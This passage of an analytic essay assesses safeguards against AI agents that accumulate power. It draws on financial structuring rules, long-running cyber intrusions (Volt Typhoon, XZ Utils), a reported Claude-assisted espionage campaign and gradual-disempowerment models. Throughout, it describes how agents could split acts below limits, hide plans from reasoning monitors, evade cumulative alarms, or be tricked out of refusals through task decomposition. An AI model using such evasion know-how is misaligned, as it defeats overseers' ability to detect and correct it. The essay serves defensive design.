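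Reports cost money even when nobody loses any property. Financial institutions filed about 21.5 million Currency Transaction Reports and 4.8 million Suspicious Activity Reports in 2025, according to a letter from members of Congress described by the law firm Orrick (2026). The letter also cited a 2024 finding by Congress's auditors that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of the currency reports. An unread report may still deter somebody or become useful years later, but a senior Treasury official has called the time and expense of reporting structuring data on legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*.

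### Applying the methods to AI agents

Congress, the FTC and the Treasury's auditors were dealing with people and companies. Extending their methods to AI agents is an analogy that none of this evidence tests. The analogy fits patient accumulation best, because that also involves an actor who knows the limit and stays below it.

#### Linking acts to one actor

The purchasing agent at the logistics firm could spread its requests over several accounts, or hand some of them to other programs, as the card fraudsters did with their fake merchants. The banking rules cover this by counting transactions made "on behalf of" a person as that person's own. A firm could do the same by giving each agent an identifier that passes to every program it starts and account it opens. The firm should also look for links like those between the fake merchants, such as a shared password, server or payment card.

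A bank has to add together only the transactions it knows are connected. It would be a mistake for a firm to copy that standard if its AI agent might hide the connections. It would be safer to refuse requests from any account without a known owner.

Grouping too many acts together also causes problems. If 10,000 copies of a model work for 10,000 firms and each asks for one permission, an assessor who treats them as a single actor will count 10,000 requests on the first day and learn nothing from the total. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of one model, but their message board and common project are better reasons to add their acts together. Copies should count as one actor when they share instructions, memory or a way to exchange messages.

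#### Adding over several windows

If the purchasing agent gathers fifty permissions over two years, it gains about two a month. A limit of five in any 30 days would never stop it, but a limit of twenty in any two years would stop it after about ten months, with only twenty of the fifty permissions. The firm still needs the 30-day limit, because without it an agent could take all twenty in an afternoon.

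As with the restaurant, some honest agents will cross the long limit just by doing their jobs. The firm can reduce the number by not counting permissions agents have given back. This would also give well-behaved agents a reason to return access when a task ends.

#### Treating avoidance as evidence

Suppose a manager must sign any order above $10,000. Of an agent's last 500 orders, 40 cost between $9,500 and $10,000 and two cost between $10,000 and $10,500. If nothing were pushing orders below the limit, the two counts would probably be similar. The gap suggests that the agent is splitting or trimming orders to avoid the signature, even though each order is within the rules.

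A series of orders below the limit doesn't show why the agent kept them small. An agent trained to finish tasks quickly may have learned that small orders go through faster, without wanting anything beyond a finished task, much like the restaurant owner who splits deposits because the bank's paperwork is a nuisance. The firm should correct the behaviour whatever the motive, since the limit has stopped working, but it shouldn't conclude that the agent is planning to take over the company.

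Investigators may have better evidence of an AI agent's purpose than of a bank customer's, because many agents write out their reasoning as they work. For instance, OpenAI's long-running model wrote that it was trying to get around a security scanner. But an agent could leave a plan out of its written reasoning, so a harmless-looking record doesn't rule one out.

Even a good alarm will mostly flag harmless agents if harmful ones are rare. Suppose ten agents in 10,000 have a harmful plan, and the alarm catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the rest. About 100 of the 109 agents it flags are then harmless. The IRS seized money on this kind of evidence before investigating. A firm would do better to investigate first, suspending only the permission in doubt while somebody checks the orders. It should also record how many alarms turn out to be false.

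### Where the comparison fails

A bank can add up a customer's deposits because they are all in dollars, but an AI agent's permissions have no common unit. A simple count would treat permission to read the canteen menu the same as permission to change suppliers' bank details. A firm could weight them, say at 1 point and 50 points, but somebody has to choose the weights, and an agent that knew them could collect permissions whose weights were too low. The total also wouldn't reflect the danger of permissions that are harmful only in combination.

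It's more honest to keep separate totals for things that can be added, such as money spent, systems the agent can change and places from which somebody could restart it. A person still has to judge what the totals mean together, because no calculation like the $50,000 limit can do that.

Identity checks are also weaker for AI agents than for bank customers. Banks have to check who their customers are, and the card fraudsters needed stolen names, tax numbers and good credit scores to get past similar checks. An AI agent can often open another session or start another program without proving its identity, which makes it both more important and harder to link its acts.

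Unintended aggregate harm fits these precedents worst, because it has no offender. Suppose the benefits ministry investigates any office that delegates more than 500 claims a month to AI, and each of its 10,000 offices delegates 400. Together they delegate four million claims a month, but no office exceeds the limit. The offices aren't trying to avoid the limit and may not know it exists, so their totals wouldn't cluster just below it as structured deposits do. Linking each claim to the office responsible would produce 10,000 small totals, none of them evidence of wrongdoing.

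The ministry instead has to add up claims by their effect, counting every claim in the country that no caseworker decided. The legal test for injury in the API Trade case comes closer to this than anything in structuring law, because it adds up small losses across victims and doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. But the court in that case still had sixteen companies it could order to stop.

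## Using long-running cyber intrusions as a precedent

The people behind the API Trade card fraud usually had to get a charge past each victim only once, whereas an intruder who wants to stay inside a computer network for years has to avoid detection every day. Security teams call a skilled intruder of this kind, often one backed by a government, an *advanced persistent threat*. *Dwell time* is the number of days an intruder is in the network before someone detects the intrusion. Long-running intrusions resemble patient accumulation more than split bank deposits do, because the intruder gathers access and may keep it for later use.

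### The seven stages of an intrusion

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written by three employees of the defence company Lockheed Martin, is the best-known account of how such an intrusion unfolds. It criticises companies for responding only after an intruder has got in, and for assuming that a fixable flaw was to blame, because repairing one flaw does little against an intruder who will try another later. The paper divides an intrusion into seven stages and calls the sequence a *kill chain*, adapting a military term for the steps in finding and attacking a target.

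| Stage | What the intruder does | One defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and studies a target | Watch for unusual interest in the company's website |
| Weaponisation | Hides harmful code in an ordinary-looking file | Recognise tools from earlier attempts |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, often by email | Train staff to report suspicious messages |
| Exploitation | Gets the code to run, often through a software flaw | Install software repairs promptly |
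| Installation | Sets up a lasting way back in | Run antivirus software |
| Command and control | Sends the code instructions from outside | Block the connection |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, does damage or moves to other machines | Keep records of who opened what |

The intruder has to get through every stage, so the defender needs "just one mitigation" to stop an attempt. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that intruders have no inherent advantage, contrary to the usual view. If a defender has an independent 20% chance of stopping an intruder at each stage, the intruder gets through all seven stages 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

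But a persistent intruder who makes ten attempts at those odds has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Hutchins and colleagues therefore want defenders to study every attempt, including the failures. Intruders reuse tools because replacing them all is expensive, and anything they reuse can help defenders detect the next attempt. If the defender learns enough from each attempt to halve the intruder's chance of success on the next, the chance that any of the ten succeeds falls to about 36%.

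In March 2009, Lockheed employees received three malicious emails, on the 3rd, 4th and 23rd. The last one exploited a PowerPoint flaw that Microsoft didn't yet know about and didn't fix until May 12. The defenders were still able to block it because it came through the same internet address as the second email and carried the same hidden program as both earlier ones. This example shows how the method can work, but Lockheed chose it, and we don't know how many attempts the company missed.

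### How long intruders stay hidden

The most widely cited figures on dwell time come from Google's security company Mandiant. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for investigations in 2025. That is up from 10 days in 2023 and 11 in 2024, but down from 146 in 2015, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Both groups had a median dwell time of 122 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a growing split between criminals, who strike quickly, and spies and insiders, who try to stay as long as possible. The overall median of 14 days therefore describes neither group well.

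Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them hidden access, went undetected for 393 days on average. Organisations commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, so one that discovers such an intruder on day 393 has lost the records of the first 303 days, including how the intruder got in. By the end of its purchasing agent's two-year plan, a logistics firm with the same policy would have lost the records of the first 640 days.

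Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told them in 34%, and the intruders did in 14%, often to demand a ransom. For 2024 cases, Google Cloud reports a median dwell time (the time from intrusion to detection) of 10 days when the organisation found the intrusion, 26 when an outside party reported it and 5 when the intruder did.

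All these figures come from one firm's cases, and other firms' figures differ. Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025) cites a median of seven days from Palo Alto Networks for 2024 and two days from Sophos. Sophos's figure includes customers whose networks it monitors continuously, and without those customers its median is also seven days.

The figures include only intruders who were eventually found, so a falling median could mean that defenders are finding intruders sooner or that they no longer find the most patient ones.

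### The arithmetic of staying hidden

Suppose a defender has a 1% chance of detecting an intruder each day, independent of every other day. The chance that the intruder is still hidden after n days is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 40% after 90 days and 2.5% after a year. A two-year plan would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of staying hidden, so longer plans would favor the defender.

Mandiant's figures imply that some intruders are much harder to detect than others. If all intruders had the same daily chance of detection, a median detection time of 14 days would put that chance at about 4.8%, and only one intruder in 280 million would remain hidden for 393 days.

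Now suppose that 50 of 100 intruders use a method that the defender's tools have a 5% chance of detecting each day, and the other 50 use a method that the tools can't detect.

| Time | Still hidden, if each has a 1% daily chance of detection | Still hidden, if half use an undetectable method |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 90 days | 40 | About 50 |
| One year | 2 or 3 | 50 |

In the second case, the defender gains almost nothing by waiting longer than 90 days. Its own records would also be misleading, because the median dwell time of the intruders it caught would be 14 days, the same as Mandiant's figure, even though half of all the intruders were still inside.

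The same problem affects a program that monitors an AI agent. A monitor that can't recognise a certain kind of plan one day won't recognise it the next, so 730 daily reviews may be little better than one. Suppose any given monitor has a 20% chance of being able to recognise the agent's method. If a firm uses one monitor for two years, the plan has an 80% chance of staying hidden. If the firm switches to a different kind of monitor every three months, that chance falls to 17% (0.8⁸), as long as the monitors' blind spots are independent. Monitors built on similar AI models probably share many blind spots, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

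### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. US agencies and their partners first disclosed its activity in May 2023. In February 2024 they published a fuller account, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group had entered the networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some networks, the agencies found signs that it had kept its access for at least five years.

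The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment, perhaps during a crisis or war with the United States. They based this on its choice of targets and its behaviour once inside, neither of which fitted ordinary spying. After obtaining legitimate accounts, it did little except study the network and renew its access. In one organisation, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. In another, it had reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

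The purpose is an inference, and CISA doesn't report that the group caused any blackout or cut off any water supply. If the inference is right, the case follows the same course as a purchasing agent that collects access for two years and then attacks the power grid in one night. The preparation did little visible harm, and defenders had chances to interrupt it for years, but they might have only minutes to respond to the attack itself.

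The group probably stayed hidden for so long because the victims' usual tools could not recognise what it was doing. It worked mainly through valid accounts and software already on the network, so its activity looked like ordinary administration. Luck is a much less likely explanation, since an intruder with an independent 1% chance of being detected each day would last five years only about once in 90 million tries.

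### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files. Lasse Collin and a small group of volunteers began its predecessor in 2005. Few people outside computing know XZ Utils, but nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system, came to use it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the start of the attack to October 29, 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan joined the project's mailing list. Jia Tan contributed small, useful improvements. In April 2022, another user, Jigar Kumar, began complaining that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow to release new versions. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) dates the first change that Jia Tan approved alone to December 2022. By then Jia Tan was probably a co-maintainer, a role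 that allowed them to add code without anybody else's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

On February 24, 2024, the project released a version containing a *backdoor*, hidden code that could have let an attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) records a second compromised version on March 9. The backdoor became public on March 29, after nearly 28 months of preparation but only 34 days after the first compromised release.

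Chance played a large part in the discovery of the backdoor. *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024) recounts that Andres Freund, a software developer, was measuring performance when he noticed that failed logins were using too much processing time. If the backdoor had run a little more efficiently, he might not have looked into it.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or what the backdoor was for. It could have been used for years of quiet spying. If the compromised versions had spread widely, the attacker could also have shut down many computers at once, so XZ Utils is another case of slow preparation for a possible decisive act.

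The seven-stage kill chain describes the XZ Utils attack poorly. Hutchins and colleagues define an intrusion as breaking through a trusted boundary, but Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils, gave Jia Tan access. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) uses three stages instead: legitimate contributions, growing control and release of the backdoor. Jia Tan wrote more than 500 changes across several projects, and anyone who checked the early ones individually would have found mostly useful work.

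The best time to intervene was probably while Jia Tan was gaining control of the project, for example by requiring two maintainers to approve every release. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes a similar rule. Two-person approval could still have failed, because Jia Tan seems to have had help from other accounts, and one of those could have become the second maintainer.

### When AI does the slow work

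Intrusions can take a long time partly because people have to search networks, test passwords and read what they steal. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that automated much of this work. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days establishing its extent, banning accounts and warning victims.

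Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. The operators had divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. This resembles salami tactics, except that the operators used the tactic to keep the AI system itself from refusing.

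If the chance of detection is 1% a day, an intruder who needs 122 days has a 71% chance of being caught, and one who needs four hours has a chance of less than 0.2%. But detection may depend on the number of actions instead of the number of days. If each action has a 0.01% chance of raising an alarm, 10,000 actions have a 63% chance of raising at least one, whether they take four hours or four months. Speed can also make an intruder easier to notice, and Anthropic says that the sustained activity of GTG-1002 eventually triggered detection. But if the intruder finishes in four hours and the defender needs a day to respond, even an immediate alarm comes too late to stop the intrusion, and the many small actions work like a single act.

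Other security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, digital traces that would help other defenders look for the same group. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could make the models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

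Beaumont's objection is the most serious, because without those traces outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure or who was behind the campaign. Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publication. It had originally written "thousands of requests per second", but the peak was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic reports that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. People also still made most of the important decisions, even if Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

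The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which outside investigators examined, provides better evidence that AI agents can move through a network quickly. The agents went from their first command on one of the company's servers to administrative access in less than 13 hours. This makes Anthropic's account of speed more believable but doesn't confirm the details.

Criminals have also shortened some stages without relying on AI. One group often breaks in and another carries out the main attack. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as a year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

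Faster software doesn't directly shorten some kinds of waiting. Jia Tan needed to earn Collin's trust, and Volt Typhoon may have been waiting for an international crisis. However, an AI system could run many slow attempts at once. If each has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 64%. Fifty attempts by one system would probably have similar patterns, though, so defenders who recognised one might be able to find the others.

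### How well the precedent fits AI agents

A firm that employs an AI agent has already given it access. The purchasing agent has a login, a job and permission to spend money, so it has only the last of the seven stages left to complete. If the defender had a 20% chance of stopping an attack at each stage, it would stop an outside intruder, who must get through all seven, 79% of the time, but it would stop this agent only 20% of the time.

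Lockheed faced a similar difficulty in 2011, when an intruder used valid login details. "We almost missed it," its director of cybersecurity said, according to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). His team first thought the intruder was a new person in the department. Jia Tan and the North Korean IT workers are even closer precedents, because somebody chose to give them access.

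The firm can recover some of its lost chances by listing what an agent would have to do before it could strike. The purchasing agent would have to carry its goal from one session to the next, gain access that its tasks don't require, keep that access after the tasks end, and combine it with what it already has. Against these steps, in order, the firm can clear the agent's notes, question unusual requests, let permissions expire, and stop one agent from holding certain permissions together. If each measure works 20% of the time, the four together stop the plan 59% of the time. That calculation also assumes that the measures work independently, but a manager who trusts the agent might relax all four at once.

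Developers can copy an AI model, which no defender could do with a human intruder. They can run thousands of copies in simulated firms and see whether any start to collect more access than they need. Repeated habits give away human intruders, and looking for them could work even better with AI models, because investigators who find a suspicious habit in one copy can check every other copy for it. But copying also makes an agent harder to remove, especially if it has passed on its passwords.

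Developers also have more to inspect than Collin, who had only Jia Tan's messages and code. They can often read an agent's written reasoning, replay a decision with one detail changed and examine the model's internal calculations. None of these methods can yet reliably reveal a hidden plan, partly because an agent might behave differently when it recognises a test.

There is also much less evidence that AI agents would wait. Human intruders have stayed in networks for years, while AI agents in the incidents documented so far pursued forbidden aims for hours or days. The precedent is therefore useful for designing defences against patient accumulation, but not for estimating how likely an AI agent is to attempt it.

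Long-running cyber intrusions are a poor precedent for unintended aggregate harm, which has no intruder to find. Security teams mostly detect intrusions by looking for signs of an attacker or departures from normal activity, but delegating claims to AI is normal activity at the benefits ministry. The advice to keep long records still applies, because an inspector in year fifteen can't tell how many skills the caseworkers have lost unless somebody recorded what they could do in year one.

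## Testing whether a safeguard covers both kinds

Long records help against both a hidden intruder and a slow loss of skills, but most safeguards work against one kind of harm and do little about another. To find out which kinds a safeguard covers, an assessor can ask:

- What does it observe? This could be one action, one model, everything one agent has done, or a whole institution.
- Over what period? A check that starts afresh each day can't detect a change that takes two years.
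- What can it stop, and how fast? An alarm stops nothing unless somebody can act on it in time.
- What does it assume about intent? Some safeguards work only if nobody tries to evade them, and others only if somebody is doing something wrong.

| Safeguard | What it observes | Period | What it can stop | What it assumes about intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | What a model can do in set tasks | Hours or days | The release | The model does its best in the test |
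| Approval of single actions | One proposed action | Minutes | That action | A harmful action looks harmful by itself |
| Later review of samples | Some of the finished work | Weeks or months | Later acts of the same kind | Nobody disguises the harmful acts |
| Retraining or withdrawal | Faults that people have already found | Days or months | The model's future behaviour | The fault lies in the model, which doesn't resist |
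| Access limits | What an agent can reach | Always in force | Any act that needs the missing access | Nothing, if the limits hold |
| Running totals | The sum of something countable | The aggregation window | Further acts once the total reaches a limit | Nothing, if every act enters the total |
| Measures of human influence | Who decides, and who could take over | Years | Nothing directly | People report honestly |

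What a safeguard has to do depends on the kind of harm. To stop a single decisive act, it has to work before the act is complete. To stop an agent that patiently accumulates small acts, it has to connect steps taken months apart, even if the agent knows the rules. To prevent unintended harm from many people's choices, it has to add up the effects of those choices, even though each one is within the rules.

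| Safeguard | Decisive act | Patient accumulation | Unintended aggregate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | Yes, if they show the model can't do it | Partly, if the tests run long enough | No |
| Approval of single actions | Yes, if the reviewer understands the action | No | No |
| Later review of samples | No | Partly, if reviewers connect the samples | Partly, if they measure the right effect |
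| Retraining or withdrawal | No | Partly, until the firm can't do without the agent | Partly, while people can still do the work |
| Access limits | Yes, for acts that need the access | Partly, because permitted access still adds up | No, unless they cap how much work people delegate |
| Running totals | No | Yes, if they link every act to the agent | Yes, if they count the effect across all offices |
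| Measures of human influence | No | Partly, by showing dependence on the agent | Yes, as a warning |

No row has a "yes" in all three columns, so an assessment that relies on one safeguard leaves at least one case uncovered. Access limits and running totals together would cover all three, as long as the conditions in the table hold.

Two safeguards rated "partly" in the same column don't necessarily add up to a "yes". Suppose a manager's approval and a monthly review each catch half of the bad requests an agent makes. If the two checks worked independently, they would catch 75% between them. But if the manager and the reviewer both judge one request at a time, neither will catch a plan in which every request looks reasonable.

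A capability test gives the strongest evidence of safety when the model fails it. If an agent can't disable the grid even when it tries, its intentions don't matter, at least until somebody gives it better tools or more access. At the benefits ministry, a high score can increase the risk, because the offices delegate more work to a more capable system.

Withdrawal is weaker than it looks because people have to be willing to use it. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) considers how people could permanently lose power even though they can still switch their AI systems off. Shutting the systems down might cost too much, or organisations that keep a human veto might lose out to those that don't. An assessor should therefore record whether the off switch works and what withdrawal would cost this year.

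### What to measure about human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for whole societies. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content people still create. For politics, they would track the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

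Such measures can miss a loss of influence when people remain nominally involved. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work expresses values that their human members wouldn't have chosen, the economy could drift away from what people value. Counting the people involved would not reveal this, because every team would still have a human member.

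Measuring a loss of control also requires a baseline. In a comment on GideonF's post, David Manheim objects that writers seldom define the control people have now, even though "disempowerment" implies losing it. If a ministry never knew how many claims its staff could handle unaided, it can't tell how much of that ability it has lost.

Even a large rise in delegation doesn't establish a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that an assessor must also explain why people could never recover meaningful influence. The ministry could test whether recovery is still possible by having one office work without AI for a week each year. If the office processes 90% of its usual claims in the first year and 30% in the fifth, the second result is a much better warning than the number of tasks the office has delegated.

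### Two alarms for jumps and drifts

Two simple alarms illustrate the difference between checking single events and adding them up. Suppose that each working day the ministry counts the claims that no caseworker decided. It subtracts the normal count and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count usually varies. An ordinary day then gives a reading near 0, and a reading of 3 is rare.

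A *fixed alarm* fires when one reading is above 3. If ordinary readings follow a standard normal distribution, each has a 0.135% chance of setting off the alarm, which means a false alarm about every 740 readings.

A *cumulative-sum alarm* keeps a running total. Each day, the ministry adds the reading minus 0.25 and sets the total back to zero if it has gone negative. If zₙ is today's reading, the new total is

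Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − 0.25),

and the alarm fires when the total passes 8. For example, starting from zero, readings of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.9 give totals of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.

Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture slide deck, that without the daily deduction the total would wander further and further from zero even if nothing had changed. Among all alarms with the same false-alarm rate, one that deducts half the shift the user wants to detect has the shortest average delay in detecting it, so 0.25 suits a lasting rise of 0.5.

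The statistician David Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of readings before the cumulative alarm fires. Let b be the limit plus 1.166, and let d be the daily deduction minus the lasting shift. The average is about

(e^(2db) − 2db − 1) / (2d²).

With no shift, b is 9.166 and d is 0.25, so 2db is 4.583. The average time to an alarm is (97.8 − 4.583 − 1) / 0.125, or about 738 readings, which gives almost the same false-alarm rate as the fixed alarm. With a lasting shift of 0.5, d becomes −0.25 and the average falls to (0.01 + 4.583 − 1) / 0.125, or about 29 readings. Under the same shift, the fixed alarm has a 0.62% chance of firing each day and takes about 160 readings on average.

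| Lasting shift | Fixed alarm, average readings | Cumulative alarm, average readings | Total excess before the cumulative alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 740 | 740 | None |
| 0.1 | 540 | 260 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 340 | 84 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 29 | 14 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 | 11 |

The ranking reverses for a single jump. If something pushes one day's reading up by 5, the fixed alarm fires about 98% of the time. The cumulative total rises by only about 4.75, so to pass 8 that day it usually has to start at 3.25 or more, and on most ordinary days it is lower than that.

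Bourazas notes that many users run both alarms together. Keeping the original limits would then roughly double the false alarms, to one every 370 readings. The ministry could restore the old rate by raising the fixed limit to about 3.2 and the cumulative limit to about 9.3. Detection would be only slightly worse, with the alarms catching the lasting shift of 0.5 in about 34 readings instead of 29 and the single jump about 96% of the time instead of 98%.

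The figures assume that each reading is independent of the last, which is unlikely at a ministry where a busy Monday leads to a busy Tuesday. In an example from Bourazas, a cumulative alarm designed to give one false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 if half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next. To avoid this, the ministry would have to predict each day's number from the previous ones and apply the alarm to the prediction error.

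Neither alarm is a complete safeguard. The fixed alarm could detect a blackout perfectly and still be useless, because the grid would already be down. A patient agent could also exploit the cumulative alarm, as the last column of the table shows. If it kept its daily excess to 0.1 instead of 1, it would gain more than twice as much before the alarm fired, though it would need about 260 days instead of 11.

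### Would aligning every AI system be enough?

If every AI system were aligned, meaning that it did what its developers and users intended, no purchasing agent would secretly gather power and no grid agent would attack on its own initiative. People disagree about whether alignment would also prevent gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that it largely would. Leaders with truthful, highly capable advisers would learn in advance that their policies were leading to disaster. Only a few countries and companies lead AI development, and he thinks dozens of people control them, so only a small group would have to agree to change course. These people would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and AI could help them negotiate. People would also keep their wealth. Even if nobody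 earned wages, human owners would receive the income from capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them.

Davidson concludes that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that total human disempowerment despite technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes "very rough", so this estimate is best read as his opinion.

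He also expects a gradual problem to be easier to understand and correct once it starts, but that is true only while correction remains possible. At the ministry, the evidence is clearest in year fifteen, when the people who could have taken the work back have already retired.

The first argument against him is that competition rewards delegation even to obedient systems. Suppose two firms are the same size. One lets its AI make every decision and grows by 3% a month, while the other has people approve the major ones and grows by 2%. After ten years, the second firm's share of their combined size has fallen from 50% to 24%, although both AI systems did exactly what their owners asked. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claims more generally that even if developers solve alignment to users and developers, people will voluntarily hand over more and more power in a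 vicious cycle.

Davidson could reply that the first firm's owners still receive its profits. An owner with an aligned AI could delegate every decision and remain rich. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether formal ownership would still bring real influence. It doesn't always. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how to spend what it collects. But English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, so the example doesn't show that owners would lose theirs without resisting.

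An AI system's advice also depends on whose intentions it serves. In the example of the 10,000 offices, each can save $50,000 by delegating its work, but together they risk an $800 million loss. An adviser aligned with one office manager would tell her truthfully that delegation is dangerous for the state but profitable for her office. If she asked only what was best for the office, it would recommend delegating. An adviser aligned with the whole government would recommend a limit on all the offices. Davidson's argument is strongest where one minister or a handful of leaders can impose such a limit, and weakest where thousands of separate organisations would have to agree to it.

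Davidson describes how his argument could fail. Companies might be able to build truthful AI but not sell it, because customers prefer flattery and a truthful system might make its developer look bad. Governments might also choose systems that justify their policies. Then there would be no honest adviser to give the warning. Davidson found this objection more convincing than he had expected but still doubted that it was a large threat, partly because AI has to be truthful on questions people can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to other questions.

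#### What formal models add

Several recent models cover parts of this dispute. They show what follows from particular assumptions, but they aren't evidence that real AI systems behave this way.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI systems that bid for people's cooperation. Competition between the systems raises the share people receive until the systems no longer need anything from people. Human cooperation is then worth nothing to them, however many are competing.

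In the same model, systems that do care about people would each prefer to leave the giving to another, because all of them benefit when any one gives people resources. In every equilibrium, a system gives only if all the systems that care more have already given everything they have. Two well-meaning AI systems may therefore help people less than their combined concern would suggest.

Training may also teach an AI to care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare. If α is the weight it puts on the stand-in and ψ reflects how well the stand-in represents welfare, it behaves like a system that gives welfare itself a weight of

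αψ / (1 − α + αψ).

If α and ψ are both 50%, that weight is only 33%. This fits Christiano's worry about pursuing whatever is easy to measure.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who repair or restore AI systems after failures and favour the aligned ones. Aligned systems can then spread even if alignment puts them at a disadvantage in normal times. This gives some support to the hope that alignment could survive competition, but only if AI systems keep depending on human repair and people keep accepting the burden of choosing which ones to restore. Even when alignment survives in the model, it may not be enough to sustain the human population.

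*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could lose control even without competition, because their power to stop an AI is an obstacle to it whatever its goal. An AI required to protect human welfare could keep people comfortable and still weaken their ability to overrule it, if its objective barely penalizes that loss. The argument draws on Tocqueville's description of a mild power that keeps its subjects in "perpetual childhood".

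That outcome would resemble gradual disempowerment, but if the AI planned it, it would be a case of patient accumulation. A running total of the decisions people can no longer reverse might expose it, and there would be one agent to stop. Whether such an AI counts as aligned depends on whether its users wanted to keep the power to veto its decisions or only wanted to be comfortable.

In the safeguard table, alignment would get a "yes" for patient accumulation, if somebody could verify that the system was aligned, and a "partly" for the other two cases. An aligned grid agent could still misread an instruction or obey a malicious one. At the ministry, alignment would help if the systems gave honest warnings to somebody with the power to limit delegation. An assessor can test whether the systems are honest by asking them if the ministry could still pay claims without them, and comparing the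 answer with the results of the yearly trial.

### Kasirzadeh's two tiers of governance

Kasirzadeh would combine central control and international monitoring for decisive risks with a network of sector bodies for accumulative ones. The central tier would include strict rules for how developers work, and both tiers would build on existing institutions.

She joins them because of what she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". Different groups use separate methods and vocabularies for social harms, catastrophic risks and existential risks, so dangers can build up in the gaps between them.

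Sharing data can reveal a combined rise that no single sector's regulator would react to. Suppose ten sectors each have a reading of 1 on the ministry's scale, well below the fixed limit of 3. If the sectors normally vary independently, their sum of 10 is about 3.2 standard deviations above normal, and a body that combined the readings would raise an alarm. If any two sectors normally have a correlation of 0.3, the same sum is only about 1.6 standard deviations above normal. The body therefore needs to know how the sectors usually move together before it can interpret the total.

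Neither tier is well placed to detect patient accumulation. An international monitor would look at the development of powerful models, and a transport regulator would look for disruption across the sector. Neither would normally know that a firm's purchasing agent had obtained its fiftieth permission. The firm would have to record the agent's permissions and pass on warning signs, especially if copies of the agent worked in several sectors.

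The proposal is also more detailed about monitoring slow harms than about stopping them. Kasirzadeh wants the sector bodies to detect when combined disruptions approach a critical threshold, but she doesn't specify how to set it beyond suggesting that it draw on risk assessments, historical precedents and expert opinion, and be revised as conditions change. Until somebody sets a threshold and gives a regulator the power to act on it, the lower tier can observe a decline but can't prevent it.

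### Safeguards that work against each other

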